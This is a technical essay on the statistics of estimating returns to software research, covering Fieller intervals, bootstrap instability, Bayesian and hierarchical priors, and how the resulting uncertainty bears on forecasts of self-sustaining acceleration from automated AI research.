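Fieller's method can produce three kinds of result, which can be shown on a graph with input growth on the horizontal axis and efficiency growth on the vertical axis. The two growth estimates give a point on the graph, and r is the slope of the line from the origin to that point. Von Luxburg and Franz draw an ellipse around the point, whose size depends on t and the standard errors. Fieller's set contains the slopes of all lines through the origin that touch or cross the ellipse.

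- If the ellipse lies entirely to one side of the vertical axis, the set is an ordinary interval. This happens when ĝ_I is more than t standard errors from zero.
- If the ellipse crosses the vertical axis but doesn't contain the origin, the set is everything outside an interval. Input growth could be zero, so r could be arbitrarily large and positive or arbitrarily large and negative, but the data still rule out some values in between.
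- If the ellipse contains the origin, the set is the whole line. Both growth rates could be zero at once, and the data rule out nothing. Without covariance, this happens when (ĝ_A/s_A)² + (ĝ_I/s_I)² is at most t².

The older software fields could easily produce the second kind of result, because their research input grew so slowly. For SAT solvers, efficiency grew at about 0.347 a year and the author count at 0.083, so the ratio is 4.2. Suppose the standard errors of these growth rates are 0.10 and 0.05. Input growth is then 1.7 standard errors from zero, and Fieller's set consists of values above 1.3 or below −23. A negative r would mean that the number of researchers had been shrinking. If we can rule that out, r is at least 1.3, with no upper limit. The delta method gives −1.3 to 9.7, which includes values below 1.3 that are inconsistent with the data and leaves out values above 9.7 that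 are consistent with them.

If the standard error of efficiency growth were 0.20 instead of 0.10, the data would exclude only values of r between about −21 and −0.6. Anyone who already believed that r was positive would learn nothing about its size. If the standard error were 0.35, the data would not exclude any value of r.

*On Some Problems of Confidence Region Construction* (2021) points out that a set in two pieces follows from taking a reciprocal. If a number could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.2, its reciprocal could be below −10 or above 5. The paper suggests estimating the inverse of the ratio instead. The inverse, 1/r, is the percentage by which research effort must grow for efficiency to grow by one percent. For SAT solvers, its interval is −0.04 to 0.75, a single range that contains the same information as the two-piece set.

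Gleser and Hwang proved in 1987 that if a method always gives a finite interval for a ratio, its true coverage can fall arbitrarily far below the stated rate. This applies to the delta method and to the usual bootstrap, which recalculates the ratio in each resample and takes percentiles. Hwang's modified bootstrap resamples the standardised difference from step 3 of Fieller's procedure to choose t, so it can produce unbounded sets. It also handles skewed data better than Fieller's method. However, Franz found that with fewer than 15 observations both kinds of bootstrap covered the true value slightly too rarely, and yearly AI series are shorter than that.

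Selective reporting can also invalidate the 95 percent coverage of Fieller's method, because that figure includes cases where the confidence set is unbounded. If researchers publish an estimate of r only when its interval is finite, the published intervals can contain the true r far less than 95 percent of the time.

### US productivity

Ratios can also be unstable in long series. Erdil and colleagues fitted the Jones law to 66 yearly changes in US productivity and estimated the standard errors from 100 bootstrap runs.

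| Parameter | Estimate | Bootstrap standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 5.42 | 2.51 |
| λ | 1.33 | 0.82 |
| r = λ/β | 0.245 | 17.4 |
| r, using only runs with λ > 0 | 0.251 | 0.056 |

Productivity grew at 1.41 percent a year and research input at 5.15 percent, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an estimate of 0.27 for r. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who assembled the data, assumed λ = 1 and got about 0.32.

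The standard error of 17.4 is 71 times the estimate. β is only about 2.2 standard errors from zero, so a few bootstrap runs can give a β close to zero and therefore a very large ratio. Erdil and colleagues point out that the theoretical standard error is infinite, because r is roughly the ratio of two imperfectly correlated normal variables. The figure of 17.4 therefore depends on how close to zero β fell in these 100 runs, and another 100 runs could give a very different figure.

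Six of the 100 runs had a negative λ. Leaving them out reduced the standard error by a factor of about 300.

The strong correlation between productivity and research input explains why six runs matter so much. At 0.974, it reduces the effective sample size for estimating λ and β separately from about 67 to 67 × (1 − 0.974²) ≈ 3. It also ties the two estimates together. If a run overstates the effect of research, it can still fit the data by also overstating how quickly ideas get harder to find. In an ordinary regression, the estimates of λ and β would have the same correlation of 0.974. Combined with the standard errors in the table, this implies that the runs lie close to the line

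β ≈ 1.5 + 3λ

Along this line, r is λ/(1.5 + 3λ). It equals 0.13 when λ is 0.3, 0.22 when λ is 1 and 0.29 when λ is 3, and it stays below one third for every positive λ. The denominator, β, reaches zero only when λ is about −0.5, so requiring λ to be positive excludes the region where the ratio grows without bound. This keeps r in a narrow range, even though λ could be almost anything from near zero to 3.

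### Whether λ can be assumed positive

The assumption seems reasonable at first, because a negative λ would mean that more research slows progress, which Erdil and colleagues call unrealistic. Economists often go further and set λ to 1.

But that argument applies to true research effort, while the estimate uses a proxy. If the proxy were unrelated to productivity, its true coefficient would be zero and its estimate would be negative about half the time. The data don't rule this out, since the likelihood-ratio test of λ = 0 gives p = 0.13 and the six negative runs out of 100 suggest p ≈ 0.06. Erdil and colleagues think this strengthens earlier criticism of the choice of input measure.

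The standard error of 0.056 is therefore valid only if we have other reasons to trust the proxy. It leaves out the possibility that the proxy is wrong, which is the main doubt raised by the full set of bootstrap runs. If attenuation explains the weak result, λ is positive, but measured spending may still be a poor guide to how fast effort grew.

The infinite standard error is also misleading, because it suggests that r might be huge. With a correlation of 0.974 between the two estimates, Fieller's method gives a 95 percent interval of about −0.50 to 0.31 without any assumption about the sign of λ. Most of the uncertainty is about whether r is above zero. But the result is fragile, because β is barely far enough from zero for the interval to be bounded, and the 99 percent set excludes only values from about 0.34 to 0.64.

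Dividing by β causes much less trouble for Stockfish, because its estimated β is about seven standard errors from zero. The published standard errors imply a correlation of about 0.5 between the estimates of λ and β, which gives a Fieller interval of 0.54 to 1.15. The delta method gives nearly the same interval.

### Testing whether r is above 1

Often the question is only whether r exceeds 1, and this doesn't require dividing anything. If input growth is positive, r is above 1 exactly when g_A − g_I is above zero. The difference has a standard error of

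√(s_A² − 2s_AI + s_I²)

The difference between two normal estimates is also normal, so it has a mean and a variance no matter how close g_I is to zero. The test is Fieller's procedure applied to the single value r = 1. With regression estimates, the corresponding test is whether λ − β is above zero, provided β is positive.

| Case | Difference | Standard error | Standard errors from zero | Fieller's 95% set for r |
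|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency and input both triple each year | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.44 to 1.85 |
| Efficiency triples, input doubles | 0.41 | 0.36 | 1.1 | 0.66 to 4.0 |
| SAT solvers, with the assumed errors | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.4 | above 1.3, or below −23 |
| US productivity | −4.1 | 1.7 | −2.4 | −0.50 to 0.31 |
| Stockfish | −0.08 | 0.07 | −1.1 | 0.54 to 1.15 |

The first three rows use growth rates, with s_A = 0.3 and s_I = 0.2 in the first two. The last two rows use λ − β, with the correlations given above.

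An estimate of r is significantly above 1 at the 5 percent level if the growth rate of efficiency minus that of input is at least 1.645 standard errors above zero in a large sample, or 2.13 with four degrees of freedom. If efficiency triples and input doubles each year, the estimated r is 1.58, but the difference is only 1.1 standard errors. With the same errors and a large sample, efficiency would have to grow about 3.6-fold a year to pass the test.

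The SAT example passes the large-sample test even though nobody could put an upper limit on r. For US productivity, the difference is 2.4 standard errors below zero. This is evidence against r > 1, though only for the measured input, and it holds even though the bootstrap standard error of r is infinite.

The test avoids the instability of the ratio, but any bias in the growth rates still affects it. If an author count grows 0.3 a year faster than true effort, the estimated difference is too low by 0.3, however small its standard error. The one-sided p-value for the second row, 0.13, is not the probability that r is below 1, which can't be calculated without a prior.

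A negative β reverses the meaning of r. Suppose λ = 0.4 and β = −0.1, so that ideas get slightly easier to find. Then r is −4, which looks like a very poor return to research, but λ − β is 0.5, so growth would speed up in the simplest model of automated research.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by first stating the condition for acceleration as a sum. Let k be the percentage rise in research effort that follows from a one percent rise in efficiency. A one percent rise in A changes the rate of new discoveries, dA/dt, by 1 − β percent directly and by a further kλ percent through research effort. Growth accelerates if

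(1 − β) + kλ > 1

which is the same as kλ − β > 0. They divide by β to get the familiar condition kr > 1 only after assuming that β is positive.

The same approach therefore works for thresholds other than 1. On the steady path with positive input growth, the test is whether the difference k g_A − g_I is above zero. The standard error of this difference is √(k²s_A² − 2k s_AI + s_I²). If efficiency and input both triple each year and k is exactly 0.5, the difference is −0.55 with a standard error of 0.25, which puts it 2.2 standard errors below zero. This is enough to reject r = 2 at the two-sided 5 percent level in a large sample, but not with four degrees of freedom.

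## Borrowing strength from other fields and from priors

A single growth observation is consistent with infinitely many parameter values in the Jones law. For example, if efficiency grew tenfold in a decade, a researcher can pick any positive λ and β and find a θ that reproduces that growth exactly. Narrowing down r requires information from outside the series, such as a prior or estimates for other fields.

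### A prior and one observation

Erdil and colleagues used priors for computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming, the four fields where they had only an average growth rate. They gave λ and β independent half-Cauchy priors, with density

p(x) = (2/π) / (1 + x²), for x > 0

The median is 1, and the density falls slowly enough that 5 percent of the probability lies above 12.7. A value above 3 is as likely as a value below one third, and the same holds for any other number and its reciprocal.

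The ratio of two such variables has an even wider distribution. Its density is

p(r) = (4/π²) × ln r / (r² − 1)

The prior for r has a median of 1 and a 90 percent range from 0.027 to 37.5. It gives even odds that r is above 1, the simplest threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

The estimate then takes four steps:

1. Choose values of λ, β, θ and the size of the random shocks from their priors.
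2. Calculate how probable the observed efficiency gain would be with those values and the recorded growth in research input.
3. Weight the values by that probability.
4. Repeat for many sets of values. The weighted collection approximates the posterior distribution, which combines the prior with the data.

In practice, a sampling algorithm concentrates on the values that fit well. Erdil and colleagues found that some of the most efficient algorithms worked poorly with so little data, and that a slower one could be more reliable.

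| Field | Median λ | Median β | Median r | 90% interval for r | r by division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.41 | 0.99 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.48 | 1.02 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 2.14 | 0.65 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

For computer vision, the range for r narrows from a factor of about 1,400 in the prior to a factor of three in the posterior. The separate exponents remain poorly determined. For computer vision, λ could be anything from 0.29 to 6.0.

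Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes all four medians as above 1, but not significantly. That is too cautious for SAT solvers, whose 90 percent interval lies entirely above 1, although the growth rate used to estimate it comes from a rough tie between old and new solvers.

### Where the narrowing comes from

One number can rule out so much mostly because of an assumption about θ, which sets the pace of progress. The units of θ depend on how the researcher measures efficiency, effort and time, so a prior for θ needs a time scale.

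Erdil and colleagues chose the scale so that efficiency and input would typically grow exponentially together, as they do in many fields. In effect, they wrote θ as ψ × r × g_I, with both A and I set to 1 at the start, and gave the multiplier ψ (psi) a prior centred near 1. If input grows at a constant rate and there are no shocks, solving the Jones law gives

A^β = 1 + ψ(I^λ − 1)

where A and I are now the final values. With ψ = 1 this reduces to A^β = I^λ, so r = ln A / ln I, which is the ratio of growth rates. The prior thus builds in a strong suggestion that the field began close to its steady path, and that's why three of the four medians are within about 15 percent of the result from division.

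The interval comes from random shocks and from the possibility that ψ isn't 1. If efficiency has grown a great deal, a different ψ changes the estimate of r by a proportion of roughly

−ln ψ / (β ln A)

More total progress therefore means a narrower interval. The growth in ln A was 9.2 for computer vision, 7.3 for SAT solvers, 3.0 for reinforcement learning and 2.2 for linear programming. On a logarithmic scale, the intervals widen in that order.

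A half-Cauchy prior for ψ puts 59 percent of the probability between one third and 3. With β held at 1, those limits give an r between 1.28 and 1.62 for computer vision, and between 0.89 and 2.21 for linear programming. The data give no basis for choosing where to centre ψ, but a researcher who thought that progress typically starts at three times the steady pace would centre it on 3, which would lower the central estimate for linear programming from 1.51 to 0.89.

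Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale matters, because when progress is much slower than the scale implies, the update attributes part of the shortfall to diminishing returns, which lowers r. Their prior also adds a positive amount to ψ when β is below 1, to keep efficiency from reaching zero in the model with shocks. This probably helps explain why all four medians are below the results from division.

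They also warn that such intervals understate the uncertainty. The calculation assumes that the Jones law, the author counts and the efficiency figures are correct, and a single observation can't show how well the model fits. They still prefer the method to division, which relies on the same model and gives no interval.

Ho and Whitfill used the same approach to get their paper-based interval for language models, which lies entirely above 1 and has a higher central estimate than those for computer vision and reinforcement learning. Their laboratory measure gives 1.1/1.15 ≈ 0.96. The prior can't resolve this disagreement because it contains no information about which measure of effort is better.

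### A common distribution for several fields

Other fields can supply information that a vague prior lacks. If r is between 0.8 and 3.5 in five kinds of software, a value of 30 in a sixth would be surprising. A hierarchical model puts this reasoning into numbers by treating each field's true r as a draw from a common distribution:

ln r = μ + a deviation with standard deviation τ

Here μ (mu) is the centre of the distribution and τ (tau) measures how much fields really differ. If τ is 0.4, a typical field's r differs from the centre by a factor of about 1.5. Each field's estimate also has an error, with standard error s on the logarithmic scale.

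When τ is zero, every field has the same r, and the best estimate for each is the overall average. When τ is very large, the other fields are irrelevant. In between, the model draws each estimate towards the centre, which statisticians call shrinkage or partial pooling. The weight on the field's own estimate is

τ² / (τ² + s²)

and the rest goes to the centre. Imprecise estimates therefore move furthest.

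The four posteriors and the earlier Stockfish estimate allow a rough calculation if each is treated as log-normal, meaning that ln r is normally distributed with standard deviation s. For the four posteriors, s = ln(upper limit/lower limit)/3.29. For Stockfish, s ≈ 0.15/0.825 ≈ 0.18.

1. Average the five values of ln r, weighting each by 1/s². The result is 0.08, or an r of 1.08.
2. Divide each field's distance from that average by its s, square the results and add them up. The total is 8.7. If all five fields had the same r, it would be about 4 on average, one less than the number of fields.
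3. Convert the excess into an estimate of τ². The formula divides it by Σw − Σw²/Σw, where w is 1/s². This gives 4.7/25.9 ≈ 0.18, so τ ≈ 0.43.
4. Average again with weights of 1/(s² + τ²). The centre becomes 0.31, or an r of 1.36, with a standard error of 0.27.

| Field | Estimated r | s | Weight on own estimate | r after partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 | 0.18 | 85% | 0.89 |
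| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.33 | 63% | 1.41 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 0.51 | 41% | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.63 | 31% | 1.42 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.77 | 23% | 1.29 |

The estimate for SAT solvers changes most, because it is both far from the centre and imprecise. For linear programming, the main benefit is a narrower interval. If τ is exactly 0.43, the 90 percent range for linear programming shrinks from 0.25–3.10 to about 0.64–2.6.

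The returns in a field with no data of its own could lie anywhere in the common distribution. The standard deviation for predicting them is √(0.18 + 0.27²) ≈ 0.51 on the logarithmic scale, which combines the differences between fields with the error in the centre. Five fields leave about three degrees of freedom, so a 90 percent range extends 2.35 standard deviations either side of the centre, which gives returns from 0.41 to 4.5.

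This range can serve as a prior for language models. Suppose the estimate from language models alone is 0.96, with a standard error of 0.4 on the logarithmic scale. Its 90 percent interval is 0.50 to 1.85. If we use a normal distribution for simplicity, combining this estimate with the prior from the other five fields gives 1.09, with an interval of 0.65 to 1.83. The lower limit rises noticeably, but the upper limit hardly changes.

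The calculation counts the prior twice, because the four posteriors already contain it and are fed into a second model as if they were raw data. The half-Cauchy prior for r is roughly equivalent to a normal distribution for ln r with a mean of zero and a variance of 4.9, so we can subtract its contribution. Doing so moves the centre from 1.36 to 1.39 and widens the range for a new field from 0.41–4.5 to 0.39–4.9. The effect is small because the prior is wide. The correction does not remove the assumption about ψ, which accounts for most of the narrowing in the estimates. Without that assumption, the four single observations would provide almost no information.

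The log-normal shape is also only approximate. The posteriors have sharper peaks and heavier tails than a log-normal distribution, so an s based on the middle half of each posterior is 25% to 40% smaller. With those values, the centre is 1.45, τ is 0.47 and the range is 0.41 to 5.1. A full analysis would fit all five fields in one model, starting from the original growth rates.

### How little five fields reveal about τ

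The range for a new field depends heavily on τ, and five fields are too few to estimate τ well. A 95 percent confidence interval for τ, based on the same sum of squares, runs from 0 to about 1.5. If τ is 0, every field has the same r, and if it is 1.5, typical fields differ from the centre by a factor of 4.5.

The estimate of 0.43 for τ depends mainly on the gap between chess and SAT solving, and it drops to zero if either field is left out. Without SAT solvers, the remaining four fields differ no more than their errors would lead us to expect, and the common r is 0.97, with a 90 percent interval of 0.76 to 1.25. Without Stockfish, the common r is 1.73, with an interval of 1.16 to 2.57. Both intervals are much too narrow because they treat the fields as alike, and an estimate of zero from four imprecise values is weak evidence that they are.

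Giving τ a prior avoids fixing it at one value. In 2006 the statistician Andrew Gelman showed that some priors intended to be uninformative can strongly affect the result when τ may be close to zero. He suggested a uniform prior in many cases, and a half-Cauchy or similar prior when there are few groups. The table shows that five groups is near the point where the choice of prior matters.

| Treatment of τ | Value or median of τ | 90% range of r for a new field |
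|---|---|---|
| Fixed at zero | 0 | 0.85 to 1.4 |
| Half-Cauchy prior with a median of 0.5 | 0.39 | about 0.5 to 3.8 |
| Estimated from the sum of squares | 0.43 | 0.41 to 4.5 |
| Uniform prior | 0.59 | about 0.3 to 6.7 |
| Fixed at the upper confidence limit | 1.5 | 0.09 to 23 |

The first and last rows use extreme assumptions. The middle three rows use defensible ones, but their upper limits still differ by a factor of nearly two.

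Another option is to borrow τ from a different literature. *Modelling variation in the metr uplift study* reanalyses a single METR trial on AI assistance in this way. It assumes that the average effect varies between studies as much as it does in medical and economic trials. The 95 percent credible interval for repeated trials then runs from −55 to +193 percent, so the original result is compatible with both large speed-ups and large slowdowns. A researcher could do the same for r, using its spread across crops, medicines and computer chips. The result would depend on whether software fields differ from one another as much as those industries do.

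### Whether the fields are comparable

The hierarchical model assumes that the fields are exchangeable, meaning that before we see the estimates, the fields' names give us no reason to expect r to be higher in one than in another. The fields can still have different values of r.

For language models and chess, this is hard to believe. Stockfish is one program with one narrow goal, and its developers can test a small change by having two versions play each other. Ho and Whitfill point out that improving a leading language model may require experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs. Progress in language models may also depend on better training data, which has no obvious counterpart in Stockfish.

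SAT solving is even less like neural network research, because its programs follow explicit rules. Erdil and colleagues note that progress has been much faster on some kinds of problem than on others. A new technique can make one family of formulas easy and leave another as hard as before. The high r for SAT solvers could reflect the choice of problems or the slow growth of a small research community more than anything that would carry over to neural networks.

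Computer vision is more plausibly comparable to reinforcement learning, because both fields train neural networks by similar methods on similar chips, and they exchange ideas. Pooling only these two fields gives an r of 1.47, with a 90 percent interval of 0.91 to 2.37 if both have the same true r. Two fields are too few to test that assumption. A model with separate groups for neural networks and other software would be more plausible than one common distribution, but it would have to estimate the variation within each group from only two or three values.

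Epoch AI places more weight on Stockfish than on the other fields because its data are the best. That is reasonable for learning about software research in general. For language models, however, a rough estimate from a more similar field may be more useful than a precise one from chess. In the calculation above, Stockfish gets 35 percent of the weight in the centre, and that share does not depend on how similar chess is to language modelling.

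The estimates for the five fields also cover different kinds of efficiency, from training a model to running a finished program. Some of the estimated variation between fields may therefore come from these different measures, and τ would be smaller if all five fields used one definition.

### Errors that the fields share

Partial pooling averages estimates, which reduces their errors only if those errors are independent. The four Bayesian estimates take their author counts from OpenAlex, a public database of research papers. Ho and Whitfill also used OpenAlex to count language-model papers.

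Suppose all four author counts grow 0.03 a year too fast because of the drift considered earlier. Correcting for that would raise r most for SAT solvers and linear programming, and leave Stockfish unchanged. The centre of the common distribution would move from 1.36 to 1.69, and τ would rise from 0.43 to 0.63. A shared error can thus distort both the average and how much the fields appear to differ. Adding ten more fields from OpenAlex would make the centre look more precise without removing the error.

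Adding language models as a sixth field creates a more direct overlap. The counts for computer vision and language models both require the label "deep learning", so if the database applies that label too freely in recent years, both counts grow too fast. A paper on models that handle images and text can also appear in both. A researcher could allow for this by assuming a positive correlation between the errors in the two counts, but would have to guess its size or check a sample of papers by hand.

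The four Bayesian estimates also share a prior, so if research fields usually start well above or below their steady paths, the assumption about ψ biases all four in the same direction.

### Priors from the economics of innovation

Economists have studied research in many industries, and priors based on their results could replace the very wide half-Cauchy priors. The strongest reason to switch is that the current estimates of λ are implausibly high. All four medians in the first table are above 1, which means doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic.

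Evidence from other research supports a lower λ. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort. Forethought's *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* links to the same work in splitting r into this effect and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. For academic research, *Measuring Science* estimates that a one percent rise in research spending goes with about 0.5 percent more papers and 0.6 percent more citations. If each paper contributed equally to progress, λ would be about 0.5.

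Here, a more informative prior for λ widens the interval for r instead of narrowing it. With λ fixed at 0.5, letting ψ vary between one third and 3 gives r between 1.09 and 2.13 for computer vision, compared with 1.28 to 1.62 when β was fixed at 1. For linear programming, the range widens from 0.89–2.21 to 0.76–3.6. When λ is low, a field takes longer to settle onto its steady path, so its average growth rate depends more on where it started. Part of the apparent precision of the published intervals therefore comes from values of λ that few economists would accept.

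A prior for β is harder to justify. A second meta-analysis cited by Erdil and colleagues found only weakly diminishing returns to the existing stock of ideas, which suggests a small β. But Bloom and colleagues, assuming a λ of 1, estimated a β of about 3.1 for US productivity. With λ at 0.5, a β of 0.2 would give an r of 2.5, while keeping the ratio of λ to β from the US data would give an r of 0.32. The literature could therefore support a prior for r well above 1 or well below it.

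The choice of prior would largely determine the result where data are scarce. Suppose a researcher centres a log-normal prior for r on the US figure, with a standard deviation of 0.8 on the logarithmic scale. This prior puts 90 percent of the probability between 0.09 and 1.2. Combining it with the estimates in the first table lowers r from 1.44 to 1.16 for computer vision and from 1.08 to 0.60 for linear programming. The linear programming estimate would then depend almost as much on an economy-wide figure that mixes farming, medicine and retail as on the evidence from linear programming.

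The economic estimates have many of the same weaknesses as the AI ones. *Measuring Science* reports that published data implied sharply diminishing returns to academic research, but the apparent effect disappeared in a newer dataset covering an expanding set of publications. The *Pop-Up Journal*, a project of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, was set up because estimates of the return to research spending still vary substantially after decades of work. It notes a growing recognition that the return may depend on context. If so, the wide spread of results across industries is a better guide to a prior than any average of them.

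Erdil and colleagues recommend starting from an uninformative prior to avoid using the same evidence twice. A researcher who already knows that AI software has improved quickly may choose a prior with a high r, then update on the same rapid improvement. If there are independent reasons for a narrower range, they suggest adding them to the analysis as evidence. For λ, that would mean including the economic studies' results as data, with an allowance for how much software research may differ from the research those studies cover. Readers could then see how much of the final interval came from evidence about AI and how much from elsewhere.

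## What the uncertainty does to the case for self-sustaining acceleration

Three recent assessments of whether automated AI research would speed up on its own use central values for r of 1.2, 0.96 and 1. All three are close enough to the threshold that an ordinary error in one input can change the answer.

### A range of 0.4 to 3.6

In a 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden modelled AI progress after AI systems take over all AI research, with computing hardware held fixed. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Their measure of software includes capability as well as efficiency. An improvement doubles software if it is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI system. They started from the estimate for computer vision and adjusted it five times.

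| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| × 2 | Efficient training also makes systems more capable | 2.8 |
| × 1.45 | Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| × 0.75 | Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| × 9/16 | Larger hardware no longer opens up new easy gains | 1.7 |
| − 0.5 | Researchers use up some of the gains before full automation | 1.2 |

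The last step assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches a physical limit about ten orders of magnitude away. Three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030 would then reduce r by 30%.

The bounds of 0.4 and 3.6 are the median of 1.2 divided and multiplied by three. Davidson and Houlden spread all the probability evenly over ln r between those bounds, so the range covers the whole distribution, not a 90 percent interval. About 58 percent of the probability (ln 3.6/ln 9) is above r = 1, which they round to 60 percent. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers.

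A distribution without hard bounds gives a similar answer. Suppose r is log-normal with a median of 1.2 and a 90 percent chance of lying between 0.4 and 3.6. The standard deviation of ln r is then ln 3/1.645 ≈ 0.67. The threshold r = 1 is ln 1.2/0.67 ≈ 0.27 standard deviations below the median on the log scale, so the probability that r exceeds 1 is about 61 percent. Halving the standard deviation would raise this probability only to 71 percent, and would require four times as many independent observations even if all the uncertainty were sampling error. Doubling the standard deviation would lower the probability to 55 percent.

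Changing one of the adjustments can matter more. The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two doubling times for image classifiers, nine months and 16 months, and the difference between them may be only noise. If the spread stays the same, removing that factor raises the median of r to 2.1 and the probability that r exceeds 1 to 87 percent. Removing the doubling for capability instead lowers the median to 0.6 and the probability to 22 percent. Davidson and Houlden chose that factor of 2 as a compromise between about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity.

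The distance to the limit is also a guess. Elsewhere, the paper allows for 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, and using those figures in the last step gives a median between 0.85 and 1.4.

An earlier analysis, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), relied on similar judgements. It gave a best guess for r of about 1 to 4, then lowered it to 0.5 to 2 to allow for fixed hardware. The midpoint of the lower range on a logarithmic scale is 1.

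When r is close to 1, whether it is above or below the threshold makes little difference to the speed of progress. In the Forethought model, each doubling of software multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(p(1 − 1/r)), where p is the response of progress to extra parallel research and has a median of 0.3. If r stayed at 1.2, software would have to double 20 times, a million-fold improvement, before the pace doubled. At 3.6, the pace would double after between four and five doublings of software. At 0.9, the pace would halve only after 30 doublings. About a quarter of the log-normal distribution lies between 0.8 and 1.25, where progress is close to exponential for a long time.

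Progress can also be very fast with r below 1. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, but software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

### An estimate from one laboratory's growth

Ho and Whitfill's laboratory-based estimate divides efficiency growth of 1.1 a year by the growth of OpenAI's computation and staff from 2022 to 2025, with weights of 0.67 and 0.33:

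r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Staff and computation both grew in those years. If AI systems replaced the staff and hardware stopped growing, better software would supply more researchers but no more chips for their experiments. A one percent gain in efficiency would then raise research input by only 0.33 percent. This percentage is the k of earlier sections. Growth accelerates only if kr exceeds 1, and here kr is about 0.32.

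The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Central value | Range tried | r | kr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 1.1 | 0.58 to 1.85 | 0.50 to 1.61 | 0.17 to 0.53 |
| Computation growth | 1.3 | 0.69 to 1.6 | 1.48 to 0.81 | 0.49 to 0.27 |
| Staff growth | 0.85 | 0.69 to 1.10 | 1.00 to 0.89 | 0.33 to 0.29 |
| Weight on computation | 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.75 | 0.99 to 0.93 | 0.40 to 0.23 |

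The range for efficiency is the 95 percent interval from the 2024 study of language models. The range for staff runs from a doubling to a tripling each year, and the range for the weight comes from Ho and Whitfill. The lower figure for computation is a yearly doubling, which they treat as a minimum for OpenAI's recent growth. The upper figure allows for falling prices, because the 1.3 measures spending. If the price of computation fell by a quarter each year, the quantity would have grown at about 1.6.

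Changes to efficiency or computation growth can move r across 1, but no single change in the table brings kr above 1. Combining the most favourable value of every input gives an r of 2.7 and a kr of 1.1, just over the threshold. With the other inputs at their central values, efficiency would have to grow about 33-fold a year for kr to reach 1. That is toward the upper end of the 80 percent interval of 2 to 50-fold in Epoch AI's February 2026 review.

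The low kr therefore depends less on the measured growth rates than on the assumption that the weight on computation stays at 0.67 no matter how many automated researchers there are. If researchers can substitute for computation more easily than this assumption implies, the weight on computation shrinks as their number grows, and the threshold for r eventually returns to 1. If they are worse substitutes, computation eventually limits progress regardless of r.

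Even if computation limits the acceleration, the limit could be high. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which negative values of a parameter ρ mean that labour and computation are complements. At ρ = −0.2, unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30. If labour and computation start with equal weights, the maximum is 0.5^(1/ρ), or 32. With a weight of 0.67 on computation, it is about 7. Whitfill and Wu's data don't settle whether labour and computation are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes in the main estimate, but very strong complements if the analysis assumes that useful experiments must keep pace with the largest training runs.

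Eth and Davidson also raise the possibility that better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs. If every one percent gain in efficiency cut that computation by one percent, k would return to 1 and kr to 0.96. But if useful experiments have to be about as large as the biggest training runs, the number that fixed hardware can run stays the same as algorithms improve.

### The 15 percent threshold

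Cunningham and colleagues start from their r of 1, with efficiency and research input both tripling each year. To link efficiency to research, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. A regression across models gives a slope of 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training computation. They assume that efficiency raises capability as much as computation does. If u is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point, progress accelerates when

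r × 6.5 × u > 1

With r = 1, u has to exceed 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15, which means that one extra point on the index would have to make research about 15 percent more productive.

The observed value comes from comparing two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic staff surveyed about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported a fourfold gain. Over 16 points, that is (ln 4)/16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9 percent per point. The left side of the condition is then 0.56, so by this calculation progress was not accelerating on its own.

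The result changes if efficiency grows tenfold a year, the central estimate in Epoch AI's review. With the other figures unchanged, r is ln 10/ln 3 ≈ 2.1 and the threshold falls below the observed 9 percent.

| Yearly efficiency gain | r | Required productivity gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.00 | 15.4% |
| 3.5× | 1.14 | 13.5% |
| 6× | 1.63 | 9.4% |
| 10× | 2.10 | 7.3% |

The comparison reverses at about sevenfold a year. The second row uses an estimate for all stages of training that Cunningham and colleagues also cite, so counting every stage does not necessarily give a rate near tenfold.

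The observed 9 percent may be too high, since Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure behind it is very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. A twofold gain over 16 points is only 4.3 percent a point, and at that rate efficiency would have to grow about 50-fold a year to reach the threshold. The survey also measured people's own productivity, while u covers all research effort, including computation. If labour has a weight of 0.33, even a fourfold gain in labour productivity adds only about 2.9 percent a point.

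But 9 percent is an average, and the latest models may contribute more per point than earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the recent value would be 17 percent, enough to pass the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to keep rising.

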